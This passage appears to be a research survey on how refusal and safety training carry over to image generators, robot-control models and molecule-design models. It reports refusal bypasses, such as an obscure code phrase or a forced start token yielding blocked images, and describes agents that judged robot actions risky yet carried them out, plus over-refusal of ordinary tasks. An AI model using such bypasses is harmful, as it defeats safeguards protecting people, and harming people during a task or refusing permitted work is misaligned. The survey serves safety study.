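The refusal rate averaged 24% but varied widely between runs. Two of the three models never refused the obscure phrase, so the third must have refused it about 72% of the time. All three had the same training data, so the difference was due to chance. A provider that did not know about the phrase could not test whether its model refused it.

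The 89% result is encouraging because it shows that a few written refusals can control image output when the model is free to write. These refusals were of image requests, so they resemble the grounding-format safety data that taught models to refuse to draw boxes.

The team also put the start-of-image token back at the beginning of the reply, and the trained models could still draw feet. This is unsurprising, because the second stage taught the models only what to write before a picture. That training changed whether they started drawing, but it was unlikely to change what they could draw.

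### Drawing without being able to describe

Aerni and colleagues attribute the low refusal rate for the obscure phrase to what they call modal aphasia, in which a model can draw something accurately but cannot describe it. On this account, Janus-Pro could turn "secondary balance units" into a picture of feet without connecting the phrase to "feet", the word it had learned to refuse.

For their first evidence, they asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5, to reproduce nine famous film posters and, in separate conversations, to describe them. Another model wrote a checklist for each poster and used it to grade both the picture and the description, and the team checked the results by hand. The descriptions failed 45% of the checklist entries, and the pictures failed about 6%.

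The checklists were somewhat unfair to the descriptions. Whenever a version contained an invented character or object, the team added an entry requiring it to be absent. Only the descriptions contained such inventions, so these entries counted almost entirely against them. The descriptions still did worse than the pictures without these entries. In the grading run with published counts, the descriptions got 43 of the other 122 entries wrong (35%), while the pictures got 6 wrong (5%).

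ChatGPT's design is not public, and a partly separate model may draw its pictures. The team therefore also ran controlled experiments on Janus-Pro and Harmon, using 600 portraits of fictional people, each with a random name. There was one portrait for every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessories. After training, the models drew the right features about three times as often as they could name them. When they had to choose a person's features from a list, they did little better than the roughly 20% expected by chance.

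In another experiment, made-up words stood for individual colours, shapes, patterns and positions. The models could draw combinations that were absent from the training data, so they had not simply memorised whole pictures. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of pictures, but it scored below the 25% expected from guessing when asked in text which position a word referred to.

Both experiments used the new names only as prompts for images, so the models never saw text explaining the names. The gap may therefore come from the training data as much as from the design of the models. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports a similar gap after knowledge editing. When researchers edited a fact on only one side of a model, either understanding or generation, the outdated version tended to persist.

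Modal aphasia would weaken several safety methods that depend on words. A developer who filters out explicit training images by their captions will miss those with innocent captions, and the model may learn to generate their contents under other names. Refusal training then has to cover names the developer has never heard of. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) found a related problem with methods that make a model forget a subject. Forgetting carried over less well from text to questions with images than in the opposite direction, though the models in that study did not generate images.

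*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) used refusal directions from text to make vision-language models refuse to caption unsafe images. This suggests that a signal learned in text can also respond to what an image shows. Those models produced only text, however, so the result doesn't show that the same signal would stop a model from generating an unsafe image.

### Did the refusals simply miss a name?

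The Janus-Pro result may have a simpler explanation. None of the refusals mentioned "secondary balance units", so the model may not have learned to refuse requests containing that phrase. A text-only model might fail similarly if it learned to refuse questions about feet and then received one in code. Models also comply with many harmful requests written in Tajik or in unusual tokens, and neither case involves generating images.

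The most direct check would be to ask the trained models in text what the phrase means, which Aerni and colleagues do not report doing. If the two models that never refused could explain the phrase correctly, modal aphasia would not be the cause. Another check would be to teach the phrase to a copy of Janus-Pro through written definitions instead of pictures, then repeat the refusal training. If that copy reliably refused requests containing the phrase, learning it through pictures would be the likely cause of the failure.

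The existing evidence is mixed. The experiments with faces make modal aphasia plausible, since they used the same model and also trained only its language part. But "secondary balance units" suggests feet, and one of the three models refused it most of the time, so the refusals could sometimes extend to the new name. Drawing feet with a forced start does not favour either explanation, because forcing the start bypasses refusal whatever the model understands.

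The right fix depends on the cause. If the refusal training did not cover a name, a developer could teach the model in text what known code words mean. If the model cannot describe what it is about to draw, the developer may need to check the picture itself. Aerni and colleagues suggest letting models visualise as part of their reasoning. Telling ChatGPT to visualise a poster before describing it did not help, but ChatGPT could not generate an image at that stage.

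The danger also depends on whether a model has learned the code word. *EAR* (2025) tested Janus-Pro on prompts for nudity and found that the model seemed unable to interpret some niche terms.

### Harm in pictures and in text

The Janus-Pro experiment covers one artificial subject. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares outputs more broadly, testing 15 models on 6,802 harmful requests across seven tasks. Four tasks produce images: drawing from a text prompt, editing an image, combining two images, and editing over several turns. The other three produce text in response to text, an image or both. Three judge models graded every output, and their average scores agreed closely with human ratings.

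The table gives the percentage of outputs judged harmful in seven of the models. The averages are calculated from the published rates and cover only the tasks that each model supports.

| Model | Text to image | Average, image output | Text to text | Average, text output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 30.4 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 48.3 | 36.4 | 33.0 |
| BAGEL | 66.8 | 60.7 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
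| Janus-Pro | 64.1 | 64.1 | 50.3 | 36.4 |
| Show-o | 60.6 | 60.6 | 15.5 | 6.9 |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8 | 36.1 | 44.3 | 37.2 |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6 | 32.6 | 43.1 | 42.5 |

Nine of the 12 models that produced both text and images were more harmful on average when they produced images. Show-o had the largest gap, and GPT-5's rate of harmful output was nearly four times as high for images as for text.

These differences are not refusal gaps, because the image and text requests were not matched. The team wrote 781 harmful scenarios for images and adapted each to the four image tasks, so the comparison between drawing and editing is well controlled. For the three text tasks, the team wrote and adapted a different set of 1,226 scenarios. Gemini's images and text also came from different models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

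Lack of ability also makes some models look safe. The judges rated each output from 0 to 3, with 0 for a refusal and 1 for a harmless answer. Show-o produced no harmful text when responding to images, but its average rating there was 1.00, which is what a model would score if it never refused and every answer was harmless. Similarly, the low image averages of OmniGen2 and Nexus-GEN come mostly from combining images and editing them over several turns, which are harder than generating one from a prompt.

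In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in some models. They tested 16 models on Uni-SafeBench, their benchmark of 2,939 harmful requests across seven tasks. JanusFlow gave safe responses to 76.2% of the requests for images and 16.2% of those for text. For Emu3, the figures were 70.8% and 17.3%. Whether images or text look safer evidently depends on the model and the requests.

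Uni-SafeBench reports a refusal rate of zero for image generation in all the open unified models it tests. Its judge could label text as a refusal but could label an image response only as safe or unsafe, so the rate would be zero even if a model had declined. Peng and colleagues argue that separate image generation makes it structurally difficult for these models to refuse, which is consistent with how Janus-Pro and Harmon work.

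### What happens to refusal in text

Uni-SafeBench also provides evidence on whether adding image generation makes a model less safe in text. Peng and colleagues gave 630 harmful text requests to unified models and to the language models they were built from. The table gives the percentage of safe replies, counting refusals as safe.

| Original language model | Safe replies | Unified model | Safe replies |
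|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 98.1 | Show-o2 | 89.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 98.1 | Tar-7B | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 98.1 | BAGEL | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 96.5 | Tar-1.5B | 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 96.5 | Harmon | 79.7 |

All five unified models were less safe in text than the original. The loss varied greatly between models built from the same original, so it depends on how developers extended the model.

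To look for the cause, the team measured the probability that each model gave to refusal openers at the first token of its reply. It was 0.942 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.173 in Tar-7B and about 0.00002 in BAGEL. They also calculated the entropy of the first token,

$$H = -\sum_i p(i)\log p(i)$$

which is close to zero when a model strongly favours one token and rises as the probability spreads over many. It was 0.10 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.54 in Tar-7B and 2.88 in BAGEL. The training had apparently undone much of the preference for refusal openers, which is where Qi and colleagues found that safety training has most of its effect. The measure is imperfect, though, because the judge counted only 27.3% of Qwen's replies as explicit refusals.

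The new tokens may contribute, since Tar sometimes wrote image tokens in reply to text-only requests. But the comparison lacks a control model with the same additional training and no image output. Peng and colleagues note that open unified models generally receive no further safety training after their vocabulary is extended. Since benign fine-tuning alone can weaken refusal, these results cannot show that learning to generate images was responsible.

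Janus-Pro does not belong in the table, because Uni-SafeBench lists the model it was built from as a base model. Janus-Pro gave safe replies to 63.5% of the text requests, compared with 64.8% for DeepSeek-VL-7B-Base, which was built from the same model but does not generate images. Janus-Pro probably had little tendency to refuse requests even before it was trained to generate images.

### Refusals by the model and by the product

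In a commercial image generator, the model can write a refusal, or a filter can block the request or the finished picture. Lee and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. They counted a written refusal as coming from the model, and an error message or a missing output as coming from the system.

For text, most of GPT-5's refusals came from the model, while most of Gemini's came from the system. For images, every refusal by either product came from the system. GPT-5's lower rate of harmful images is therefore not evidence that the model itself had learned to refuse. An outside test can't fully determine where a refusal came from, because a product could show an error message when the model itself refused.

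One advantage of filters over written refusals is that a filter that examines the finished picture could detect feet whatever name the user had typed. But a filter works only in the product that runs it. People who download an open model can run it without a filter, which leaves only the model's own training to prevent such pictures.

Recent image-generation products still rarely refuse requests when the harm lies in how someone could use the picture. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tested image generators on such requests, and GPT Image 2 had the highest refusal rate, at only 5.38%.

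### Changing the image codebook

A developer can also make harmful images harder to generate, even when the model does not refuse. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) does this by changing the codebook. The model first generates images from a set of prompts and identifies the harmful ones. It then rewrites the prompts that produced the harmful images, changing as little as possible, and generates safe versions.

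For each pair $i$ of harmful and safe prompts, the team recorded the codebook vectors that the model used in the harmful picture, $A_i$, and in the safe one, $B_i$. They averaged the differences over $n$ pairs:

$$D = \frac{(A_1 - B_1) + (A_2 - B_2) + \cdots + (A_n - B_n)}{n}$$

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the few directions that account for most of $D$. With these directions as the columns of $V$, the team removed them from the codebook $W$:

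$$W' = W\left(I - VV^{\top}\right)$$

For a single direction, this is the operation Arditi and colleagues used to erase refusal, applied here to features linked to harm. The erasure also damages ordinary pictures, so the team then fine-tuned the codebook on safe images, allowing only changes that would not restore the erased directions. They repeated the whole process with more pairs each time, and the gains levelled off after about three rounds.

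The table shows the results on I2P, a set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. The harm rates are averages over seven categories, calculated from the published figures. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs from real photographs, so a lower score is better.

| Model | Harmful before (%) | Harmful after (%) | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 1B | 34.0 | 18.7 | 68.8 | 70.7 |
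| Janus-Pro 7B | 29.6 | 16.7 | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| VILA-U | 32.3 | 17.4 | 69.7 | 69.9 |
| Emu3 | 33.0 | 18.7 | 66.4 | 68.1 |
| LlamaGen | 32.7 | 18.9 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| OmniMamba | 32.6 | 19.0 | 70.7 | 70.9 |

The repair reduced the number of harmful pictures by a little under half in every model. It worked best on sexual content, which fell from 12% to 4% in Janus-Pro 1B. Shocking content was still common in that model after the repair, falling from 53% to 32%.

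Image quality fell only slightly, mainly because of the fine-tuning. On a measure of how well pictures match harmless prompts, the score fell from 30.5 to 26.1 after the erasure and recovered to 30.2 after fine-tuning. On GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects, the score fell from 0.64 to 0.62. A comparison method that edits the model's weights instead left more sexual content (7.5% of pictures, compared with 4.4%) and reduced quality more, lowering GenEval to 0.54 and raising FID from 68.8 to 92.1.

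Unified models sometimes draw nudity in response to a harmless prompt, such as a request for a painting of a gorgeous woman. Refusing that request would be over-refusal, but a model with a changed codebook can still produce a suitable picture. Changing the codebook also acts on the contents of a picture instead of the words in a prompt, so it might work for subjects with obscure names, although the team did not test this.

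The repair depends on the model's ability to recognise harm in its own pictures. On 500 pictures for each of four kinds of harm, the model's accuracy ranged from 78% for shocking content to 91% for violence. It did less well on harms that are harder to see, such as fraud, where adding human labels lowered the rate of fraudulent content after the repair from 17% to 14%. The method also requires a codebook, so it cannot repair models such as Harmon, which generate continuous image representations and have no way to refuse.

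## Robot actions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a vision-language model trained further to output robot movements. A typical VLA cannot write a refusal while it controls a robot, so the closest it can come to declining is to keep still. In a recent test in hazardous household scenes, seven of eight VLAs never kept still.

Ordinary chat models can also control robots, by choosing movements through something like a tool call. They can still write text, including refusals, but they refuse dangerous actions much less often than they recognise the danger when asked about it. VLAs can also learn to refuse. Training on demonstrations of refusal sharply reduced hazardous actions in two of them, though it is unclear how far this effect extends to new hazards.

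### From words to movements

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first models called vision-language-action models. They write each robot action as a string of eight numbers: one for ending the task, three for moving the robot's hand, three for rotating it and one for setting the gripper. Each continuous quantity is divided into 256 levels, and each level is assigned a token. One version of RT-2 reused the tokens for ordinary integers, and another overwrote the 256 rarest tokens in the vocabulary, so neither needed a larger output head.

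*OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open model with 7 billion parameters that works in much the same way. Its developers took the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training movements, $q_1$ to $q_{99}$, and cut it into 256 equal bins. A movement $a$ within that range falls into bin

$$k = \left\lfloor 256 \cdot \frac{a - q_1}{q_{99} - q_1} \right\rfloor$$

For example, if sideways movements range from −20 to 20 millimetres, each of the 256 bins covers about 0.16 millimetres, and bin 128 means almost no movement. The tokenizer of Llama 2, OpenVLA's language model, had only 100 spare tokens, so the developers overwrote the 256 least used tokens in its vocabulary.

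RT-2 can output only action tokens when the prompt is a robot task, so it cannot refuse in words, as in the invented example of forced output. Its command for ending a task could in principle serve as a refusal, but its developers meant it to signal success.

Other VLAs don't output actions as tokens. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduces OpenVLA-OFT, which replaces OpenVLA's output layer with a small network that returns continuous values. The π0 and π0.5 models use flow matching, as some image generators do, to produce a short sequence of movements guided by the language model's internal state, whatever that state contains.

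Most VLAs learn by imitation, as Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*. Given an instruction $\ell$ and the observations so far, $o_{\le t}$, training raises the probability of the action $a_t$ that a demonstrator took:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, \ell)$$

OpenVLA's developers trained the model on 970,000 demonstrations, passing through them 27 times, and calculated the loss only on action tokens. If every demonstration carries out its instruction, this loss never rewards the model for declining an instruction.

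A vision-language-action (VLA) model is still better able to refuse than an image generator that can only draw, because "no movement" is a valid output. But a robot that has declined to act looks the same as one that is confused, so someone has to interpret its stillness, as they would a placeholder refusal in a bounding box.

### Hazards in a simulated kitchen

*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LBJ-Bench, which tests whether robots cause harm when given instructions that are dangerous to follow. It has 91 hazardous scenes and 12 safe ones, all on a simulated tabletop. In one scene, the robot is told to close a microwave while a cat is in the way of the door. None of the hazardous tasks can be completed safely, so the robot should not do them.

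A program checks the simulator's state after every step and records harm if, for example, the door touches the cat. The simulator has no fire or heat, so "harm" means a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner. When the team forced each task to its goal, the program recorded harm in all 91 hazardous scenes and none of the safe ones. It also agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 98 of 100 sampled episodes.

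The team counted a VLA as refusing if its gripper stayed within 3 centimetres of its starting point and touched nothing. The table gives the percentage of hazardous episodes that ended in harm and the percentage of safe tasks completed. "Retrained" models had further training on 540 hazard-free demonstrations of similar tasks.

| Model | Harm, hazardous scenes | Completed, safe scenes |
|---|---|---|
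| OpenVLA | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, retrained | 11.0 | 16.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| π0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| π0, retrained | 13.8 | 33.3 |
| π0.5 | 19.0 | 19.4 |
| π0.5, retrained | 34.6 | 38.9 |
| π0.5-Safety | 20.9 | 25.0 |

Only the released OpenVLA stayed still, in 4.4% of hazardous episodes. It also completed none of the safe tasks, so this was probably failure rather than refusal.

The low harm rates mostly reflect incapacity. π0 had a harm rate of only 2.0%, but it could not do any of the harmless tasks either. The retraining data contained no hazards (a baby appeared only with harmless objects such as toy cars), yet harm rose in all three retrained models as they became more competent. Both before and after retraining, π0.5 caused harm about as often as it completed safe tasks, roughly as expected if it treats hazardous and safe scenes alike. That comparison is loose, because the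 safe scenes are few and don't match the hazardous ones task for task.

### What the original models could refuse

The results don't show that robot training destroyed refusals these models had learned in text, because the models may have had few to begin with.

OpenVLA's language model is Llama 2, which Meta released in a base version and a chat version. Only the chat version had safety training. If OpenVLA descends from the base version, its failure to decline is weak evidence that refusal was lost. π0 and π0.5 started from PaliGemma, a small VLM intended for further training rather than for use as a chat assistant, so PaliGemma may also have had little safety training. Nobody appears to have measured how often either starting model refused before it became a VLA.

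Training a model to control robots can destroy its other abilities. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) compared PaliGemma with two VLAs built from it. On a standard set of questions about images, PaliGemma scored 53.8, π0.5 scored 8.2 and π0-FAST, a variant that outputs action tokens, scored 9.9. A model that can no longer answer simple questions about images is unlikely to be able to explain why it refuses an instruction.

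The team restored much of this by merging weights, as ElChat's developers did for new languages. They took the difference between the VLA's and the VLM's weights in each layer and split it into separate components, $\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$. They then learned how much of each to keep:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{VLM}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\, \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_k \le 1$$

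The merged model is the VLM when every $\alpha_k$ is 0 and the VLA when every $\alpha_k$ is 1. The merged π0.5 scored 48.7 on the image questions and still completed about 90% of its robot tasks. An equal-weight average of PaliGemma and π0-FAST completed no robot tasks.

Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, tried to prevent the damage. They described movements in ordinary language, so that the robot data looked more like what the VLM had already been trained on, and then trained only a small set of added weights. This design is relevant to refusal because the model writes its movements in the same language it would use to decline.

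It is not yet known whether a VLA built with either approach would refuse harmful requests. Aissi and colleagues measured captioning, question answering and robot skills. Restoring these abilities might not restore refusal, and even if it did, refusal might not carry over to the part of the model that produces movements. A useful test would be to take a VLM that reliably refuses in text, turn it into a VLA both in the usual way and with Hancock and colleagues' method, and give each version the same harmful requests as questions and as robot tasks.

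### Chat models in control of a robot

Chang and colleagues put twelve general-purpose VLMs in the same scenes as the VLAs. Each VLM saw camera images and replied with up to three commands, such as picking something up at a chosen point in the image. The available commands included "refuse". The system prompt did not mention safety, but it stated that the home and everything in the images were real, because without that sentence the VLMs often called the baby a doll.

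Separately, the team showed each VLM the same scenes and instructions and asked only whether following the instructions would pose a safety risk. The table gives percentages for eight of the twelve. A refusal counted only if the agent gave the danger as its reason.

| Agent | Judged risky | Refused | Harm | Completed, safe scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 72.2 | 26.0 | 75.0 |
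| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9 | 72.2 | 23.8 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9 | 59.3 | 31.1 | 83.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0 | 56.8 | 39.2 | 86.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6 | 12.8 | 63.4 | 69.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77.7 | 10.6 | 54.2 | 83.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5 | 7.0 | 67.4 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 8.3 |

Ten of the twelve models judged more than 87% of the instructions risky, but only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused in more than 70% of episodes. Gemini 4 Argon's caution was selective, since it completed 91.7% of the safe tasks and so refused at most 8.3% of them. Qwen3-VL-235B caused almost no harm, for the same reason as π0.

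The gap between judging and acting is real but probably smaller than it looks. Asking a model whether something is risky prompts it to consider risk. The team also asked only about hazardous scenes, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. GPT-6 Luna's score of 95.6% may partly reflect a tendency to answer yes.

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) come closer to a matched comparison in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*. They gave seven frontier models five tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, and varied only the form of the response. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for step-by-step instructions, and 84% of the time when a system prompt told them that they controlled a robot and asked for a plan in text. When they actually controlled the simulated robot, they refused 18% of the time, although the prompt included the same list of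 objects.

The change is clearest in three tasks, which involved the compressed air, a screwdriver in a toaster and a power bank in water. In these tasks, the models refused 172 of 210 requests for a plan but never refused when they controlled the robot with the same object list. Images can't fully explain the drop, because refusal had already fallen to 25% when the models wrote a control program without seeing any images.

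The low refusal rates do not seem to come from the simulator either. On a real two-armed robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials in which they directed the gripper's position. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every text request, refused none of its trials on the robot.

The gap varies by task, and in one it reversed for some models. Both Claude models always complied when asked in chat how to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. As robot controllers, the models refused this task more than any other. On the real robot, about half of the refusals made before any movement cited the possibility that the doll was a real infant. Five tasks with one wording each are too few to reliably estimate how often models would refuse other requests, but the drop in the average refusal rate from 84% to 18% is too large to attribute to a few odd tasks.

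### Why the agents caused harm

To explain the 1,224 harmful episodes in the main LBJ-Bench run, Chang and colleagues had a language model sort them by the short notes the agents wrote as they worked. In 48.7% of them, the agent never mentioned the victim or the hazard in its notes. In 26.2%, it mentioned one of them but showed no sign of seeing a danger, often using the baby as a landmark for where to put something down. In another 16.3%, it saw a danger and went ahead anyway, and in the remaining 8.7% it misread the scene, for example by taking a lit stove to be off.

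The largest group suggests that the agents weren't thinking about danger, but the notes are weak evidence of what an agent had noticed, because they were short and written after the agent had chosen its actions. Asking for reasoning before the actions made little difference, with harm at 41.0%, compared with 39.5% when the agents wrote no reasoning. Reminding the agents that the people and animals in the images were living beings raised refusal from 27.3% to 36.6% and lowered harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. At least some of the failures therefore seem to come from inattention rather than a lack of knowledge.

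Agents also refused more often when the original instruction stated the harm, as in putting a knife on a baby (37.4% of the time), than when only the image revealed it (18.2%). Refusal training in text would presumably help most with the first kind of scene, because the instruction contains harmful words to recognise.

The kind of hazard matters even more for the best agents. About a quarter of the scenes involve poisoning, usually from a closed medicine bottle or cleaning product placed near food or within reach of a child or kitten. By the published rates, these scenes account for 56 of Claude Fable 5.2's 71 harmful episodes, 45 of Gemini 4 Argon's 65 and 71 of GPT-6 Astra's 107. Claude Fable 5.2 caused no harm in the scenes with burns, collisions or electricity. Its overall harm rate of 26.0% mostly reflects a failure to recognize that a bottle in the wrong place is dangerous, which is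 a much milder failing than the figure suggests.

Chang and colleagues classify a harmful episode as an alignment failure when the agent saw a danger and went ahead. These make up 67.6% of Claude Fable 5.2's harmful episodes. In one of them, the agent put medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby". It was guarding against a collision and had missed the risk of poisoning, so the label makes it sound more reckless than it was.

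### Teaching a VLA to decline

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of incapacity by pairing scenes that require nearly the same movements, only one of which is dangerous. For example, a robot might insert an object into a harmless slot in one scene and into a power socket in the other. If a model manages the safe task but not the dangerous one, lack of skill is a less likely explanation for the failure.

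The team also recorded how far each attempt went. An attempt could reach "commit", the point just before the harm becomes hard to avoid, without finishing the task. This identifies cases where a robot carries a fork to the socket and then drops it, which a simple success rate would count as safe.

Chen and colleagues first trained four VLAs on safe demonstrations only. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the dangerous ones. By the end of training, π0 succeeded at 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones. The researchers call this "hazard amplification", though it needs no special explanation if the models learned how to make the movements but not when to avoid them.

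To address the problem, the researchers added an equal number of refusal demonstrations, generated by a program. In each, the robot received a dangerous instruction, began moving towards the objects and then returned to its resting position before reaching the commit point. The table gives average rates over the tasks.

| Model and training | Safe tasks completed | Dangerous tasks completed | Dangerous tasks, reached commit |
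|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, safe only | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| VLA-Adapter, with refusals | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| π0, safe only | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| π0, with refusals | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The commit rates fell along with the success rates, so the drop in success was not just due to clumsier movements near the end of a task. Success on safe tasks did not fall. Tests on a real robot arm used a mannequin in place of a baby and an unplugged power strip. In these tests, refusal demonstrations cut π0's average success on dangerous tasks from 39.6% to 0.4%. Its success on safe tasks was 46.0% before and 47.4% after.

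This is the best evidence that a model can refuse through its movements, but it does not show that the models learned to recognise danger in general. The refusal demonstrations came from the same kinds of scene as the tests, so a model could have just learned which instructions to avoid. The remaining failures fit this reading because they were mostly in pairs that look and sound alike, such as handing a baby a safe object or a dangerous one. Testing the repaired models on hazards absent from the refusal demonstrations would show how much they had generalised.

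π0.5-Safety, the safety-trained model in LBJ-Bench, never declined and caused harm in 20.9% of hazardous episodes. This does not contradict the results above, because its training had a different aim. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 19,664 demonstrations of robots completing tasks without collisions, and deliberately left out the tasks about refusing dangerous instructions to keep them as a clean test. The model learned from this data to avoid collisions while pursuing a goal, but not to reject the goal itself.

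The two benchmarks also define refusal differently. A model trained on Chen and colleagues' demonstrations would start towards the objects and then turn back. LBJ-Bench would probably count that as a failed task rather than a refusal, because the gripper would have moved more than 3 centimetres. Its finding that VLAs almost never refuse holds for the models it tested, because their training contained no refusals, but the 3-centimetre rule would undercount refusals by a model trained to turn back.

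Chen and colleagues also tried an outside check, a separate VLM that looked at the scene and the instruction and could replace the robot's next movement with a command to hold still. It caught 77% of dangerous tasks on average and raised false alarms on 10% of safe ones, but it missed every threat to property, such as throwing away valuables. In a related test, it caught 92% of dangers from the text alone and 24% from the image alone. A check that relies so heavily on wording would probably do worse in scenes like the cat and the microwave, where the instruction sounds harmless.

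### Stopping halfway

Refusing at the start of a task is not enough if the danger appears later. The VLM agents in LBJ-Bench rarely reconsidered after starting a task, and 88% of their safety refusals came before the robot arm had moved.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, tested whether VLAs that had learned to avoid a task could also stop partway through it. The original model began the task, and then the altered one took over. Some altered models never turned on a stove when they were in control from the start, but did so every time they took over midway. This resembles the shallow protection that Qi and colleagues found in text.

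If a robot stops a task by letting go of a wine bottle, it avoids finishing the task but the bottle falls. Liu and colleagues therefore took demonstrations of the forbidden task and replaced the target action at every step with a command to hold the arm still and leave the gripper as it was. They trained the model on these edited demonstrations and ordinary demonstrations of the permitted tasks.

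The original model completed 99.7% of forbidden tasks after a takeover. Training modelled on HazardArena's refusals, in which the robot returns to its resting position, lowered this to 11.6%, with a drop or similar incident in 4.1% of episodes. Training the robot to hold still lowered completion to 1.3%, with no such incidents. When the training left out ordinary demonstrations, the robot also stopped doing any permitted tasks in the two task groups where the team tried this.

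The method forbids tasks that the developer has identified in advance, so it doesn't help a robot decide whether closing a microwave is dangerous in a given situation. It also assumes that holding still is safe. The team checked this for each task with a scripted controller before training, and used the method only where holding still prevented the harm.

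## Molecules

Language models that design molecules usually write them as text, so they can decline in words, as they can before a tool call. Almost no one has measured whether they do. The main safety study of molecular models graded written laboratory procedures instead of molecules. The clearest result about molecules themselves is over-refusal by a chemistry model, which declined about one in nine attempts at ordinary design tasks.

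### How models write molecules

The usual format for molecules is SMILES, which spells out atoms and bonds in ordinary characters. Ethanol is written CCO, for two carbons and an oxygen, with the hydrogens left out. Digits mark rings and parentheses mark branches. A language model can write these strings with the tokens it already has.

Some developers give pieces of molecules their own tokens, while others add only markers. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model from the research organisation FutureHouse. Four new tokens mark where the model's reasoning and answer begin and end, and the model writes the molecule between the answer markers as ordinary text.

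A third design changes the model's input. A molecule is naturally represented as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as the lines between them. A graph encoder turns the graph into vectors, and a projector passes them to the language model, as in some audio models. Models with this design generally still answer in text.

Some generators also use no natural language, so they cannot refuse in words. One example is Reinvent, which writes SMILES strings and adjusts itself to raise a score. *MOLRGEN* (Formont, Darrin and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of Reinvent with language models on 100 drug-design prompts. The best of 16 molecules scored 0.78 on average for Reinvent and 0.64 for the strongest language models, although Reinvent had first trained on 100,000 molecules. A language model's refusal does not stop someone from using a generator like this.

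### Why a harmful molecule can look harmless

A person or a filter can recognise a harmful paragraph by its words, but a SMILES string, which represents a molecule's structure as text, contains no words, and few readers could tell a medicine from a poison by looking at one. The same molecule can also be written in several valid ways (CCO and OCC are both ethanol), so a filter has to convert each string to a standard form before comparing it with a list of hazardous molecules. If a molecule isn't on the list, a program would have to predict the hazard from its structure.

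The model may not recognise what it has written either. *Back to Basics* (Wang, Feng and Wei, 2026) tested whether seven existing models, mostly of 6 to 8 billion parameters, could count the non-hydrogen atoms in a SMILES string. The best was right 14.8% of the time, and none could convert a string to its molecular formula. Larger models probably do better, but a small model with this weakness could resemble Janus-Pro, which drew things it could not describe. The small model's refusals would then depend mostly on the wording of the request.

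A program can check a molecule's structure directly. During training, ether0 learned to satisfy some tasks by adding chemical groups that are undesirable in a drug. Its developers used such checks to filter these answers out of the training data and, in the last 50 steps of reinforcement learning, to give a bonus to correct answers without those groups. A similar reward could steer a model away from hazardous structures however the user phrased the request, but it would need a reliable predictor of hazard.

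### SafeMol and what it measured

*SafeMol* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested two models that accept molecular graphs, Omni-Mol and ReactXT. The harmful requests, given either as text alone or as text with the molecule's graph, were for laboratory procedures involving hazardous molecules. The models answered in text in both cases, and language models judged the answers. The harm is therefore in written instructions about known molecules, and the graph is only part of the input.

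Their benchmark, SafeMolBench, has 3,702 examples and covers 618 hazardous molecules, which the team took from regulatory sources and earlier safety studies. The examples form three groups:

- harmful requests for procedures, which the model should refuse
- legitimate requests about hazardous molecules, which it should answer
- ordinary tasks about safe molecules, taken from Omni-Mol's own data

Before any safety training, Omni-Mol attempted 50% of the harmful requests in text and 92% with the graph. It gave a usable procedure for 38% in text and 66% with the graph. ReactXT's rates fell with the graph, from 83% to 46% for attempts and from 27% to zero for usable procedures. Its answers to ordinary tasks also got much worse when it received the graph, so the drop was probably due to a loss of ability. The finding that graphs make a model more dangerous therefore comes from Omni-Mol alone.

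It is also unclear how much refusal behaviour the molecular training removed. For comparison, the team tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small text-only chat model. It attempted none of the harmful requests, but it also refused every ordinary task, so its perfect safety score is little evidence that it can tell the two apart.

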